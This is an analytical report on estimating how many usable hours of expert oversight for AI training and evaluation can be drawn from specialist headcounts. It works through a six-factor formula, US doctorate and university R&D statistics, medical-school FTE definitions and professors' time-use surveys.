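# From counts of specialists to hours of expert AI oversight

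## What a headcount, a full-time equivalent and an oversight hour measure

In expert oversight of artificial intelligence, a qualified specialist writes, judges or corrects material that developers use to train, test or check an AI model. For example, a mathematician might referee a machine-written proof, or a physician might specify what a good clinical note must contain. Governments publish how many people hold a doctorate in mathematics or a licence to practise medicine, but developers use oversight by the hour. Converting a count of people into hours requires estimating how many are still in the field, how many would take on the work, and how much of what they deliver is good enough to use.

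### Why developers want specialists

A program can check some model output without an expert, by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known one. Developers can then train a model on the results, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProfBench*, NVIDIA's set of professional tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, that few tasks can be checked this way. An investment memo, for example, has many good versions and no answer key. The usual solution is a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a good response should meet. A specialist writes the rubric once, and a language model can then use it to judge any number of responses.

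Rubrics are also used to train models. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, then rewarded a small model for meeting them. On prompts held back from training, the share of criteria the model met rose by 15.5 percentage points. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in expert-written data, so the size of the gain should be treated with some caution.

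The evidence is less settled on whether models can also write the rubrics. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges did about 26% better with human-written criteria than with criteria they had generated themselves, and the gap was about the same for lightweight judges and frontier reasoning models. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, got a result more favorable to model-written rubrics. They ranked AI-written clinical notes under rubrics from clinicians and under rubrics from a model. For the later versions of the note-writing system, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, at roughly $0.02 a rubric against $29.50. This was partly because the notes had become so uniformly good that the clinicians' own rankings diverged. Canvas Medical, which makes the system, paid for the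 clinicians' work. Ranking notes that are mostly fine is also a narrower job than deciding what a correct note is, and Shah and colleagues leave that decision to clinicians. The cost ratio therefore overstates the case for dropping the specialist, though a rubric does let a specialist oversee more work in an hour.

The shortage is largely one of quantity. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* considers mainly AI systems whose individual actions a person could assess given a lot of time, but which take so many actions that the developer has to limit the human labour spent on each. That limit determines how subtle a fault the reviewer will catch. The essay adds that if larger models learn more from each example, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer judgements and spend much more labour on each, which would complicate any extrapolation from present practice.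 Researchers have worked for a decade on techniques for stretching limited human oversight, called scalable oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. The headcount of a whole discipline therefore overstates the supply of experts for any one question in it. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on unpublished research mathematics. They wanted referees who knew the exact area of each problem, from metric geometry to von Neumann algebras, and needed several rounds of invitations to find three for each of ten problems.

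### What fills an oversight hour

Problems tend to take a long time to write. The 45 scientists who wrote research questions for *FrontierScience* (2026) aimed for tasks that would take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours. For each ProfBench task, one person wrote the prompt and about 15 to 60 criteria, then marked three models' responses against every criterion, which took 10 to 20 hours. Software engineers working on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) submit a short draft, which a reviewer must approve before they build anything. They must then supply a working solution and a grader, and confirm that the grader gives the solution 100% and the untouched code 0%.

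Grading is quicker per item, but the total time can still be large. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on occupational tasks, asked professionals to compare unlabelled pieces of work from people and from models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks, three attempts per model and three graders per attempt, each model required 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work if graders made every comparison separately. Proofs take longer to grade. For First Proof, 30 mathematicians met for two days in June 2026 to grade 39 AI solutions, with two or three referees per solution. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on 78 to 117 reports, or four to six hours per report.

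Other experts then check the work. At Surge AI, a second expert reviews each rubric and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Each GDPval task went through five human reviews on average. Patwardhan and colleagues found that expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so one expert's opinion leaves room for doubt. Errors can also remain after review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the institute corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of a mathematics benchmark that experts had written and checked.

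At the quick end, annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for search systems, spent ten minutes on a question and validators spent four. Hours are a better measure of this labour than a count of "expert judgements", because one item can take four minutes and another twenty hours.

Usable hours are those that yield a judgement good enough to use. They exclude time spent on screening, training and rejected work. Before joining *Xpertbench* (2026), candidates had to sit an exam in their field and complete a trial task, which a senior annotator reviewed. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 39 engineers contributed, and the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them. The clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed a validation test and 1,646 went into use. The usable share is therefore 53% if one counts all valid rubrics, or 28% if one counts only those used. The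 lower figure understates the usable share, because the project needed only two rubrics per case and had valid ones left over. Both figures are shares of rubrics, and the share of hours could differ if the failures took more or less time than the successes.

### Three sizes of one group

A headcount is the number of people who meet a definition, such as holding a doctorate in physics, however they spend their time. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time job, conventionally about 2,000 a year. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's handbook for research statistics, is the international standard for measuring FTEs in research and development (R&D). It defines an R&D FTE as the hours actually spent on R&D in a period divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period.

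Suppose a group has three physicists, with working patterns taken from the manual's examples. Anna does research full time. Ben has a full-time university post and spends 30% of his time on research. Carla works 40% of full-time hours for half the year and spends 60% of that time on research.

| | Headcount | FTE | R&D FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Carla | 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
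| Group | 3 | 2.2 | 1.42 |
| Hours a year, at 2,000 per unit | 6,000 | 4,400 | 2,840 |

The 6,000 in the bottom row are the group's nominal hours, the total it would supply if all three people did oversight full time. None of the columns measures spare time. Anna has the largest R&D FTE and may have almost no time free. Carla has a very small R&D FTE and most of her year is open, though she may have a reason for keeping it that way.

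By convention, nobody can exceed one FTE in official counts, however many hours they work. The OECD gives the example of academics who also consult for companies, and suggests reducing such a person to one FTE where the information exists. If a full-time researcher spent evenings on an AI training contract, those hours would add nothing to the total. Headcounts can be too high, because someone who does research at two institutions may be counted twice.

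### From heads to hours

The conversion multiplies six factors:

**H = N × a × p × h × w × y**

- *H* is usable hours of oversight a year.
- *N* is the headcount.
- *a* is the share still active in the field.
- *p* is the participation share, the fraction of those active people who have permission, are willing, and actually do some oversight in the year.
- *h* is the average weekly hours per participant, in the weeks when they work on it.
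- *w* is the number of such weeks in a year.
- *y* is the usable share of the hours delivered.

The evidence for *N* and *a* comes from employment statistics. The evidence for *p* comes from employers' rules, surveys of outside work and experiments with pay. Time-use surveys and the records of past projects provide evidence for *h* and *w*, and the estimate of *y* is based on what those projects kept and threw away.

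*p* includes both permission and willingness because the lack of either can reduce it to zero. First Proof barred its problem authors from working or consulting for AI companies from March to September 2026, so their willingness to do so made no difference during those months.

Now take an invented group of 1,000 people with doctorates in some field. Six in ten still work in it, which leaves 600. One in ten of those takes part, which leaves 60. They average four hours a week for 30 weeks, so together they deliver 7,200 hours, and half of those hours yield something usable:

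H = 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 4 × 30 × 0.5 = 3,600 hours a year

The group's nominal hours are two million, and the result is 0.18% of that, or 1.8 full-time jobs. Each participant gives 120 hours a year instead of 2,000, which reduces the total by a factor of nearly 17. Low participation reduces it by another factor of 10, and the active and usable shares combined reduce it by a factor of 3.3. Even perfect employment statistics would not account for the two largest reductions in a group like this one.

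The weekly figure has to be a mean over everyone included in *p*. Someone who graded for a single afternoon in March counts as a participant, and an average taken from a platform's most active contributors would overstate everyone else's hours.

### Why the errors multiply

The estimate is a product of six factors, so their errors multiply too. Suppose each factor could be off by 1.5 times in either direction, which is not pessimistic for something like willingness to take outside work. If all six are too high or all six are too low, the result is off by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. The 3,600 hours could then be anything from about 320 to 41,000.

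That is the extreme case, because independent errors partly cancel. If 1.5 is one standard deviation for each factor on a logarithmic scale, the combined standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 raised to the square root of six, about 2.7, and the range narrows to roughly 1,300 to 9,700 hours. But independence is hard to defend here. A looser definition of "specialist" raises *N* and probably lowers *a*, so those errors partly offset each other. An analyst who draws both *p* and *h* from people who have already signed up for AI work will probably overstate both, and those errors compound. A sensible range therefore lies between the two calculations. Knowing *N* exactly would reduce the extreme error only from a factor of 11 to a factor of 7.6.

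### Counting a discount twice

Another mistake is to discount a number that already includes the discount, which looks careful but gives a figure that is too low. The three physicists amount to 2.2 FTE and 1.42 R&D FTE, so research takes up about 65% of their working time. An analyst who multiplies the 1.42 by that 65% to allow for teaching and administration gets 0.92 and has subtracted that time twice. The mistake is easy to make with universities because, as the OECD notes, statistical offices commonly use time-use surveys to calculate R&D FTEs there. The research share in such a survey may already have been used to calculate the official figure.

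Every factor in the formula can be double-counted in a similar way. If *N* comes from a count of people employed as physicists, it already excludes those who left physics, so *a* should be 1. If a survey reports average consulting hours across a whole profession, including people who do no consulting, then *h* already accounts for *p*.

The usable share is the hardest to apply correctly, because projects often report effort per finished item. Seventeen annotators spent 945 hours on *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, and 449 questions survived, or 2.1 hours per question kept. That figure already includes the time spent screening out the others. At that rate, the invented group's 7,200 delivered hours would yield about 3,400 finished questions, or fewer if the 945 hours leave out some recruitment and training. Dividing the 3,600 usable hours by 2.1 would wrongly give about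 1,700, because that subtracts the rejected work twice.

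## Official statistics on who is employed and for how much of the week

Official statistics provide evidence for *N* and *a* in the formula. They also include figures on part-time work and full-time equivalents, which are easy to mistake for measures of spare time.

### Who the main American survey counts

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, has surveyed people with doctorates since 1973. The *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025) describes their situation in the week of 1 February 2023. NCSES sampled 125,262 people, about one in ten, from a register of research doctorates earned in the United States since 1920. It received 80,143 completed questionnaires and reports a response rate of 65%.

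The survey covers people under 76 who earned a research doctorate in science (including psychology and the social sciences), engineering or health from an American institution before July 2021. It excludes people who earned their doctorates abroad, even if they have worked in the United States for decades. It also excludes physicians and lawyers whose only doctorate is a professional one, and everyone whose doctorate is in the humanities. AI developers hire from all of these excluded groups, so the survey's total is a minimum for the number of specialists in the country.

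Recent graduates are missing too, but that gap is easier to estimate. *Retirement Experiences of U.S.-Trained Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (Chang, Selfa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey's worldwide population grew by 36,650 between 2021 and 2023. That is about 18,000 a year on a base of 1.2 million, so a three-year-old count is roughly 4% too low.

The 35% who did not respond are a bigger worry. NCSES weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on field, degree year, sex, race, citizenship, birthplace and other characteristics, but none of these measures how busy a person is. Busy people may be less likely to respond, which would make the published part-time share, 11.5% of employed people, too high. If part-timers made up only 6% of the employed people who did not respond, the true share would be about 9.6%. An error of that size would be small compared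 with the uncertainty about who would take on oversight work.

### The main split

NCSES's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* divides the survey's US residents by employment status:

| Status in February 2023 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employed full time | 803,700 | 75.9% |
| Employed part time | 104,950 | 9.9% |
| Retired | 122,450 | 11.6% |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 11,250 | 1.1% |
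| Not working and not looking | 16,600 | 1.6% |
| All | 1,058,950 | 100% |

The 11,250 unemployed specialists, across every field from soil science to nursing, are too few to be a useful reserve. In physics the estimate is 550, with a standard error of 175. Most are probably looking for a permanent job, so some would stop doing oversight when they found one.

The table also allows a rough FTE estimate. If each full-timer counts as one and each part-timer as between zero and one, the total is between about 804,000 and 909,000 FTE. Counting part-timers as half gives 856,000, or 1.7 billion hours a year. The total is fairly precise, but employers already pay for those hours.

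NCSES also publishes a "labor force participation rate", which is unrelated to the participation share, *p*, in the formula. It is the share of the population that is employed or looking for work, and it is 86.9% for the doctorate holders, against 62.5% for all American adults. NCSES's *Labor force participation rate among U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers* gives the rate by occupation, assigning people without a job to the last one they held. It ranges from 71% among schoolteachers of non-science subjects to 95% among civil engineers. The rate counts a civil engineer who would never consider AI work as participating, so using 0.87 for *p* would assume that nearly everyone takes part in AI work.

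### Part-time work by field

The averages hide large differences between fields, as these shares, calculated from the counts that NCSES publishes, show:

| Field of doctorate | Employed, as share of all | Part time, as share of employed | Retired, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 94% | 5% | 3% |
| Computer science | 91% | 8% | 7% |
| Physics | 86% | 9% | 12% |
| Chemistry | 84% | 10% | 13% |
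| Economics | 86% | 11% | 13% |
| Zoology | 72% | 12% | 26% |
| Nursing | 75% | 16% | 23% |
| Clinical psychology | 86% | 32% | 12% |

Doctorate holders in physics and clinical psychology are employed and retired at almost the same rates, but the clinical psychologists are nearly four times as likely to work part time. Psychology as a whole accounts for 12% of employed doctorate holders and 28% of those working part time. Excluding it lowers the overall part-time share from 11.5% to 9.5%, so using the overall average for physics or computer science would inflate the estimate with psychology's part-timers.

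The retired share probably depends more on a field's age than on the work itself. Neuroscience has many recent doctorates and few people old enough to retire, while zoology has the reverse. These shares will change as each group ages, so an estimate for 2030 should not assume they stay the same.

Part-time status doesn't reliably show who has spare hours, because NCSES classes people as part time if they work under 35 hours a week in their principal job, regardless of any other work they do. The agency notes that someone could be part time in that job and full time overall. For example, a psychologist who works 45 hours a week, 25 at a hospital and 20 in private practice, would count as part time, while a colleague whose only job is 35 hours a week at a clinic would count as full time despite having ten more hours free.

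NCSES could once have told these two apart because its 2008 questionnaire included questions about second jobs. The agency dropped those questions in 2010.

Answers to the survey's new questions on retirement explain some of the part-time work. Of the 104,950 part-timers, 42,600 (about 41%) had already retired from some position. When NCSES asked why they were working again, 70% said they wanted a professional identity and 58% said they wanted additional income, but only 18% said they needed the income. Many of them may have free hours, but they have chosen to keep those hours free, and a moderate fee may not persuade them to work more.

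The counts are also less reliable for smaller groups. The estimate of 3,700 part-timers in physics has a standard error of 375, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 2,950 to 4,450. NCSES withholds some figures for small fields because they are too unreliable or could identify someone.

### People who work outside their field

NCSES's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and employment status* sorts the 908,700 employed doctorate holders by their current job rather than by what they studied, perhaps thirty years ago. Of these, 489,300 work in science occupations, 127,550 in engineering, and 135,450 in related jobs such as health care, technical management and school science teaching. The remaining 156,400, or 17%, work outside science and engineering altogether, and more than half of those are in management or management-related jobs.

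That 17% understates how many people have left their own field, because a physicist who now writes software still has a science occupation. NCSES also cross-tabulates field of doctorate against occupation, and the table below gives the share of employed doctorate holders who work in the broad occupation matching their degree, including those who teach the subject at a college or university. Physicists and chemists match to "physical scientists", for example, and economists to "social scientists". The last column gives what NCSES calls the involuntarily out-of-field rate, which is the share of employed people who work in an area unrelated to their doctorate at least partly because they could not get a job in their field.

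| Doctorate | Employed | In the matching occupation | Involuntarily out of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 36,350 | 77% | 0.7% |
| Economics | 27,950 | 66% | 1.4% |
| Chemistry | 69,150 | 48% | 3.7% |
| Physics | 43,050 | 41% | 5.3% |
| Psychology | 112,100 | 31% | 1.3% |

Among employed physics doctorate holders, 59% work outside the physical sciences, but only about 5% report being pushed out of the field. The others either left by choice or do work they regard as related to physics. For instance, 7,350 are in engineering occupations and 5,500 in computing. The share of employed physicists who are "still in the field" is between 41% and 95%, depending on the definition.

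Which figure to use depends on what the overseer has to do. Someone who has spent fifteen years in finance might still be able to grade a solution to a graduate mechanics problem, perhaps after an evening with a textbook. They are much less likely to catch a subtle fault in a new result about superconductors, so the low figure is closer for research-level oversight.

These are shares of employed people, whereas *a* is a share of everyone in *N*, including retirees. Of the 82,200 people with a doctorate in chemistry, 33,150 work as physical scientists. If *N* is all 82,200, the strict value of *a* is 0.40, not 0.48.

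The psychology row shows why an analyst should not apply occupation codes mechanically. The 31% figure leaves out 41,050 psychologists in health occupations, which NCSES counts separately, and most of them are presumably treating patients. Among people with clinical psychology doctorates, 57% are in health occupations. A developer would want these people to judge a model's advice to someone in distress.

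Counting by degree can also miss experts. Of the survey's 76,900 doctorate holders who work as computer and information scientists, only 27,850 have a doctorate in that field. Another 24,600 trained as engineers and 10,150 as physical scientists. A count of computer science doctorates would therefore miss nearly two-thirds of this group.

Neither classification is detailed enough to count the people qualified for the hardest work. NCSES groups more than 200 fields of study into 77, of which four cover mathematics: applied mathematics, mathematics, statistics and other. The organisers of First Proof could not have learned from any official table how many people were able to referee a problem on von Neumann algebras.

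### Retirees who still work

The 122,450 retirees in the main table include only people who were not working in February 2023. Chang and colleagues count 194,500 US residents who had ever retired from a position, of whom 69,850 (36%) held a job at the time of the survey. These working retirees are already among the 908,700 employed people, so adding them as an extra source of labour would count them twice.

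About 40% of doctorate holders aged 71 to 75 had a job, compared with 23% of all American college graduates of that age. Chang and colleagues found that among doctorate holders aged 55 to 75 who had returned to work after retiring, 59% had a job closely related to their doctorate and 63% worked part time. About a quarter were self-employed, compared with 5% of those who had never retired. Self-employed people don't need an employer's permission, which removes one obstacle to oversight work.

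About 124,600 people are fully retired by the report's slightly broader definition, which includes retirees who are looking for work. About 95% of them said they were able to work at least part time if the need arose, but that reflects their health rather than their willingness to work. Many may not want to return, since 72% of those who had not gone back to work were very satisfied with retirement, compared with 58% of those who had returned full time.

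Retirees' actual activity is better evidence. In the previous twelve months, 36% of the fully retired had done some professional activity related to their doctorate, and 53% of those had spent at least 50 hours on it, or about an hour a week. Multiplying the two percentages gives 19% of the fully retired, or roughly 23,600 people.

Of the group, 95% could work, 36% do something professional, and 19% do it regularly enough to be useful to a developer. If those 23,600 people each did only the minimum of 50 hours, they would supply about 1.2 million hours a year, compared with 249 million nominal hours for the whole group. The real total is higher, because some of them surely do far more than 50 hours, but it includes activities they might not give up for AI oversight. Retirees also have other uses for their time, and about 30% of them gave 50 hours or more to charities and similar organisations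 in the same year.

### How official statistics turn people into FTE

NCSES's doctorate survey counts people. Research statistics that follow the OECD's Frascati Manual also count full-time equivalents (FTE) in R&D. In a company laboratory where everyone does research full time, the FTE figure equals the number of staff.

Research time is harder to measure at universities, because one salary pays for teaching, research and administration, and payroll records do not separate them. Statistical offices commonly estimate it by surveying a sample of academics on how they divide their working time. The average share spent on research is the time-use coefficient. Offices may calculate it separately for each discipline or rank, since a medical researcher and a language lecturer divide their time very differently. They then convert the staff list into full-time posts and multiply by the coefficient.

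A hypothetical university employs 500 academics whose contracts add up to 450 full-time posts. If the survey puts research at 40% of their time, the university has 450 × 0.4 = 180 R&D FTE. If it puts research at 50%, the university has 225. The difference may be due only to whether respondents count supervising doctoral students as research or teaching.

The coefficient is an average, so 180 R&D FTE could mean that everyone spends two days a week on research, or that 180 people do only research and the others do none. The people available as overseers would be very different in the two cases. Also, if teaching loads rise and the statistical office keeps using the old coefficient, R&D FTE will stay the same while actual research time falls.

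Converting FTE back to hours can undercount the work of people who work long hours. Suppose a professor works 55 hours a week for 50 weeks a year and spends 40% of that time on research. That is 22 hours a week, or 1,100 a year. Applying a coefficient of 0.4 to one full-time post gives 0.4 FTE, which is only 800 hours at 2,000 hours per FTE. The missing 300 hours come from the professor's evenings and weekends, when an academic would most likely do paid outside work, but in this case research already fills that time.

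### Headcount and FTE in American universities

American universities report both the headcount and the FTEs of their R&D personnel to NCSES in the Higher Education Research and Development Survey. NCSES's *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at higher education institutions* covers universities that spent at least $1 million on R&D in fiscal 2023. *Imputed amounts for FTEs, by personnel function* shows how much of the FTE total NCSES estimated because it had no usable figure.

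| Fiscal 2024 | Headcount | R&D FTE | FTE per person | Imputed share of FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 394,534 | 209,336 | 0.53 | 25.8% |
| Technicians | 414,120 | 204,708 | 0.49 | 21.4% |
| Support staff | 278,196 | 111,916 | 0.40 | 20.2% |
| All R&D staff | 1,086,850 | 525,960 | 0.48 | 23.0% |

University researchers therefore average a little over half an FTE each. The ratio has stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 every year since fiscal 2020. Over that time, the number of researchers grew by 15% and their FTE by 19%.

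A quarter of the researcher figure is estimated, but errors in those estimates would have a limited effect on the total. If NCSES's imputed values were all 20% too high, the total would be about 5% too high. Applying the ratio to individuals or single departments is riskier, because the average of 0.53 covers both people who do research all week and people who fit it in between lectures.

In the doctorate survey, 368,100 doctorate holders work in American educational institutions. This is close to the 394,534 researchers in the university survey, but largely by coincidence. The university survey classifies people by what they do, not by their degree, so it can include researchers who trained abroad. The doctorate survey excludes them but includes American-trained scientists who teach in schools and community colleges. Multiplying 368,100 by 0.53 would therefore produce a number that describes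 neither group.

The university figures also don't cover the 462,250 doctorate holders in business or the 78,350 in government, who together make up 59% of those employed. Their research time could be well above or below half an FTE, and their employers' rules on outside work probably differ from a university's.

### Other countries

Developers can hire overseers in any country where the work is legal and the internet is good enough, so an American count covers only part of the supply. The doctorate survey also follows people who trained in the United States and then left. In 2023 there were 163,450 of them, half in Asia and a quarter in Europe. They are more likely to be in the labour force than those who live in the United States (91% against 87%). Of those employed abroad, 63% work in education, compared with 41% of those employed in the United States.

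Worldwide totals exist, but they are weaker. In *How many researchers are there in the world?*, Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021) start from UNESCO's figure of 7.8 million FTE researchers in 2013, which they say came from employers' reports in the G20 countries. The university researchers in the American survey for fiscal 2024 would be about 2.7% of that total, but this compares a current figure for one sector with an old one for all sectors, so it gives only a sense of scale. The UNESCO figure is too old to use as an estimate of supply in 2026. The number of people must also be larger than the FTE figure, since so many researchers do research for only part of the week.

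The United States was one of the weak points in the international data. Ayan and colleagues found R&D FTE for American businesses but no usable total for the country. UNESCO's American data were extrapolated from figures about 20 years old. For education, those older figures were based on doctorate holders who named R&D as their main activity. This method can give very different results from a time-use coefficient. If everyone in a department spends 45% of the week teaching, 40% on research and 15% on administration, nobody has research as a main activity, so the department has no researchers by the first method but 0.4 FTE per person by the coefficient.

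Ayan and colleagues filled the gap with ratios from a survey of American graduates. They also converted headcounts into FTE for Peru and Israel, and left out Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria for lack of data. Differences between two countries' R&D FTE may therefore partly reflect differences in method.

### What one FTE means in a medical school

Most physicians fall outside the doctorate survey, and many of the physicians whom developers would like to hire work at medical schools. These schools also describe their staff in FTE, but they define it differently. The Association of American Medical Colleges asked its members' finance and administration staff how they define a full-time faculty post. Geboy's *Insights from the Faculty Effort Assignment Definitions Survey* reports 74 responses from 68 American schools. Of 55 central offices, 7 had no definition of 1.0 FTE and 46 had one, but in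 32 of those 46 it varied by department or type of faculty.

Respondents who described their definition in writing gave weekly figures of 37.5, 40 and 50 hours. The school with the 50-hour week expects 46 such weeks a year, or 2,300 hours. The school with the 40-hour week counts 2,080 hours a year, and a 37.5-hour week counted the same way comes to 1,950. Two physicians at 1.0 FTE in different schools could therefore have contracts that differ by 350 hours a year, nearly three times the 120 hours that each participant gave to oversight in the invented example above. Only a few respondents gave a number of hours, so the answers show that definitions vary but not how common each one is.

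The 50-hour school also applies the usual cap of 1.0 FTE, so a physician there who works 60 hours has the same FTE as one who works 50.

Clinical FTE, the part of a post that goes to patient care, is defined even less consistently. Schools set it by time, by funding or by the department's decision, and each method was in use at nearly half of the central offices that answered. One respondent defined it as whatever remains after administration, teaching and research. Respondents also disagreed on whether to count work that physicians do for patients without seeing them, such as answering messages and reviewing cases. Among central offices, 65% counted it within clinical FTE, 12% left it out, and the rest said that it varied. Among the 14 departments that answered, more left it out than included it.

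If one school counts time spent on messages as part of clinical FTE and another does not, a physician with a clinical FTE of 0.6 at the second school has less time left than one with the same FTE at the first. An analyst would need each school's definition, and often each department's, before using clinical FTE to estimate how much time doctors have left.

### Time committed and time on offer

R&D FTE measures time people have already spent on research. As with Anna in the earlier example, a high figure may mean they have little time left.

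The rest of the headcount is no easier to claim for AI oversight. Subtracting 209,336 FTE from 394,534 university researchers leaves 185,198, which at 2,000 hours each comes to 370 million hours a year. These hours include lectures, marking, patient care, committee meetings and the time for which part-time staff have no contract, so they should not be counted as unused capacity. Only the part-time staff's uncontracted hours could be free, and the university survey does not report them separately. Other jobs or childcare may fill those hours too.

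These statistics would also not reliably register oversight once it happened. Suppose a chemist spends 200 hours a year grading model outputs for an AI company. An accurate count of her R&D FTE would fall by 0.1 if those hours came out of her university research but would not change if they came out of her teaching, even though the company receives the same number of hours in both cases.

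## Time-use surveys of how specialists' weeks are filled

About 86% of the doctorate holders in NCSES's survey have jobs, so most oversight would have to fit around existing work. Time-use surveys measure how long that work takes and what it consists of. They help estimate the weekly hours (*h*) and the number of weeks (*w*) in the formula.

### How professors expect to spend their time

For *The national survey of academic researchers*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2026) emailed 131,672 professors, a random half of those they could find at the 158 American institutions with the most R&D funding. They sent the invitations between October 2022 and March 2023, and 4,388 professors (3.3%) completed the survey.

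Myers and colleagues asked respondents to predict their weekly hours over the next five years, and how they would divide them, so that one unusual year would not distort the answer. The average prediction was 49.4 hours a week. An earlier draft, *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023), reported an average of 49.1 hours from 4,357 respondents.

| Activity | Share of hours, 2023 draft | Share of hours, 2026 paper | Hours a week, 2026 paper |
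|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 37% | 36% | 17.8 |
| Teaching | 27% | 26% | 12.8 |
| Administration | 16% | 15% | 7.4 |
| Raising research funds | 9% | 8% | 4.0 |
| Clinical work | 4% | 8% | 4.0 |
| Other | 7% | 7% | 3.5 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 49.4 |

The estimate for clinical work doubled between the two versions, which the 31 extra respondents cannot explain. The likely cause is weighting. Professors of medicine and health responded at a lower rate than others and made up 29% of respondents, but they carry 42% of the weight in the 2026 figures. The later version is therefore better for estimating the supply of physicians, though the choice makes little difference for research time.

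The hours in the last column are the average share multiplied by the average week, which is exact only if people with long weeks divide their time the same way as everyone else. The error is probably small, since a correlation of 0.1 between total hours and the research share would raise average research time from 17.8 hours to 18.1.

The response rate is a more serious problem. Myers and colleagues found that respondents' publication, citation and grant records were within a few percent of the population's, and that about three-quarters of the stated salaries they checked against public records were within 30%. But neither check covers working hours, and nobody knows how long the 97% who did not respond work. If they average five hours a week more or fewer than the respondents, the true average is about 54 or 45 hours, respectively. The bias could go either way, since the busiest professors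 may be less likely to respond, while those who feel overworked may be more likely to.

### What five hours of oversight would displace

Five hours of weekly oversight would take up 10% of a professor's 49.4-hour week. If the professor made room by cutting every activity by the same proportion, research would lose only 1.8 hours.

Most professors could not spread the loss so evenly, because lectures and patient appointments have fixed times. Fundraising takes only four hours on average, and cutting it is risky for people whose salaries depend on it (grants supply 17% of the average respondent's earnings). Research usually has the most flexible schedule, so professors are likely to cut it first. Taking all five hours from research would reduce it by 28%. The research figure also includes time spent supervising other people's projects, so the percentage cut to a professor's own work could be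 larger.

Professors might instead keep all their existing work and add the oversight to it, working 54.4 hours a week. The extra hours would then come out of time for sleep, family and leisure, which the survey did not measure.

Some evidence suggests that other duties displace research. Myers and colleagues found that professors who spend more time on any other activity, apart from fundraising, tend to spend less on research. Tenured professors spend about 5.5 fewer hours a week on research and fundraising than those still awaiting a tenure decision, and about 3.7 more on administration. Over the first ten years after tenure, extra teaching, administration and other duties account for roughly 80% of the drop. The study compares different people at one moment, so it does not prove that tenure caused the change. The gap in research and fundraising time is about the size of the imagined oversight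 contract, and many professors evidently sustain their careers with fewer research hours.

The burden would also fall unevenly, because the share of the week that professors spend on research has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A professor one standard deviation below the mean spends 13% of the week on research, or 6.4 hours in a week of average length, and would lose 78% of that time to a five-hour contract. A professor one standard deviation above the mean spends 29 hours on research and would lose 17%. A developer that wants to recruit active researchers without greatly reducing their research would do better with the second professor, though that professor may also be more reluctant to give up research time.

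The damage also depends on how much each hour of research produces. Myers and colleagues compared publications per year with publications per research hour and found a correlation of 0.69. The two measures differ most for people outside the tenure track, who often publish little in a year because they have little time for research, not because they use it badly. Taking an hour from one of them may reduce research output more than their publication list suggests. These hourly figures are rough because they divide past publications by predicted future hours.

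A contract could run for only part of the year. Five hours a week for 30 weeks comes to 150 hours, or about 18% of the research time in a 48-week year. That is easier to absorb than 28%, especially if the professor can choose the weeks.

### Surveys, interviews and diaries

Other studies give quite different totals. *Faculty workweek report reflects pandemic shifts* (Krapfl, 2021) reports that tenured and tenure-track faculty at Iowa State University put their week at 54.1 hours and department chairs put theirs at 55.8. Because the answers went to the state board that governs the university, respondents might have been reluctant to report a short week.

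*The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus*, by the anthropologist John Ziker, describes a study he and his colleagues ran at Boise State University. Over two weeks of the spring semester, student assistants interviewed 30 faculty volunteers. In each interview, the volunteer went through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. and estimated how long each activity took. The interviews covered 166 days. The volunteers worked an average of 61 hours a week, including about ten at the weekend.

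Time diaries use a similar method on a much larger scale. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey, each person reports how they spent a single day, and researchers average across people and days to build a typical week. *Why Are Professors “Poorly Paid”?* (Hamermesh, 2018) analysed diaries from 481 people with doctorates who taught at colleges or universities. They had also stated their usual weekly hours, so the two methods can be compared directly.

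| Source | Who | Method | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziker | 30 volunteers at Boise State | Interviews about the previous day | 61 |
| Krapfl | Tenured and tenure-track faculty at Iowa State | Faculty activities survey | 54.1 |
| Myers and colleagues | Professors at research universities | Prediction for the next five years | 49.4 |
| Hamermesh | Academics across the United States | Recall of a usual week | 46.3 |
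| Hamermesh | The same academics | One-day diaries | 45.2 |

Detailed accounts of a day don't always give shorter weeks than general estimates. Boise State used them and is at the top of the table, so differences in who took part, when, and what counted as work probably matter more than the method. Ziker invited about 550 people and studied the 30 who agreed, all during the semester. He also counted travel, conferences and receptions as work. Without those, the week would be about 55 hours. Hamermesh's sample covers the whole year and can include people with part-time posts, both of which lower the average.

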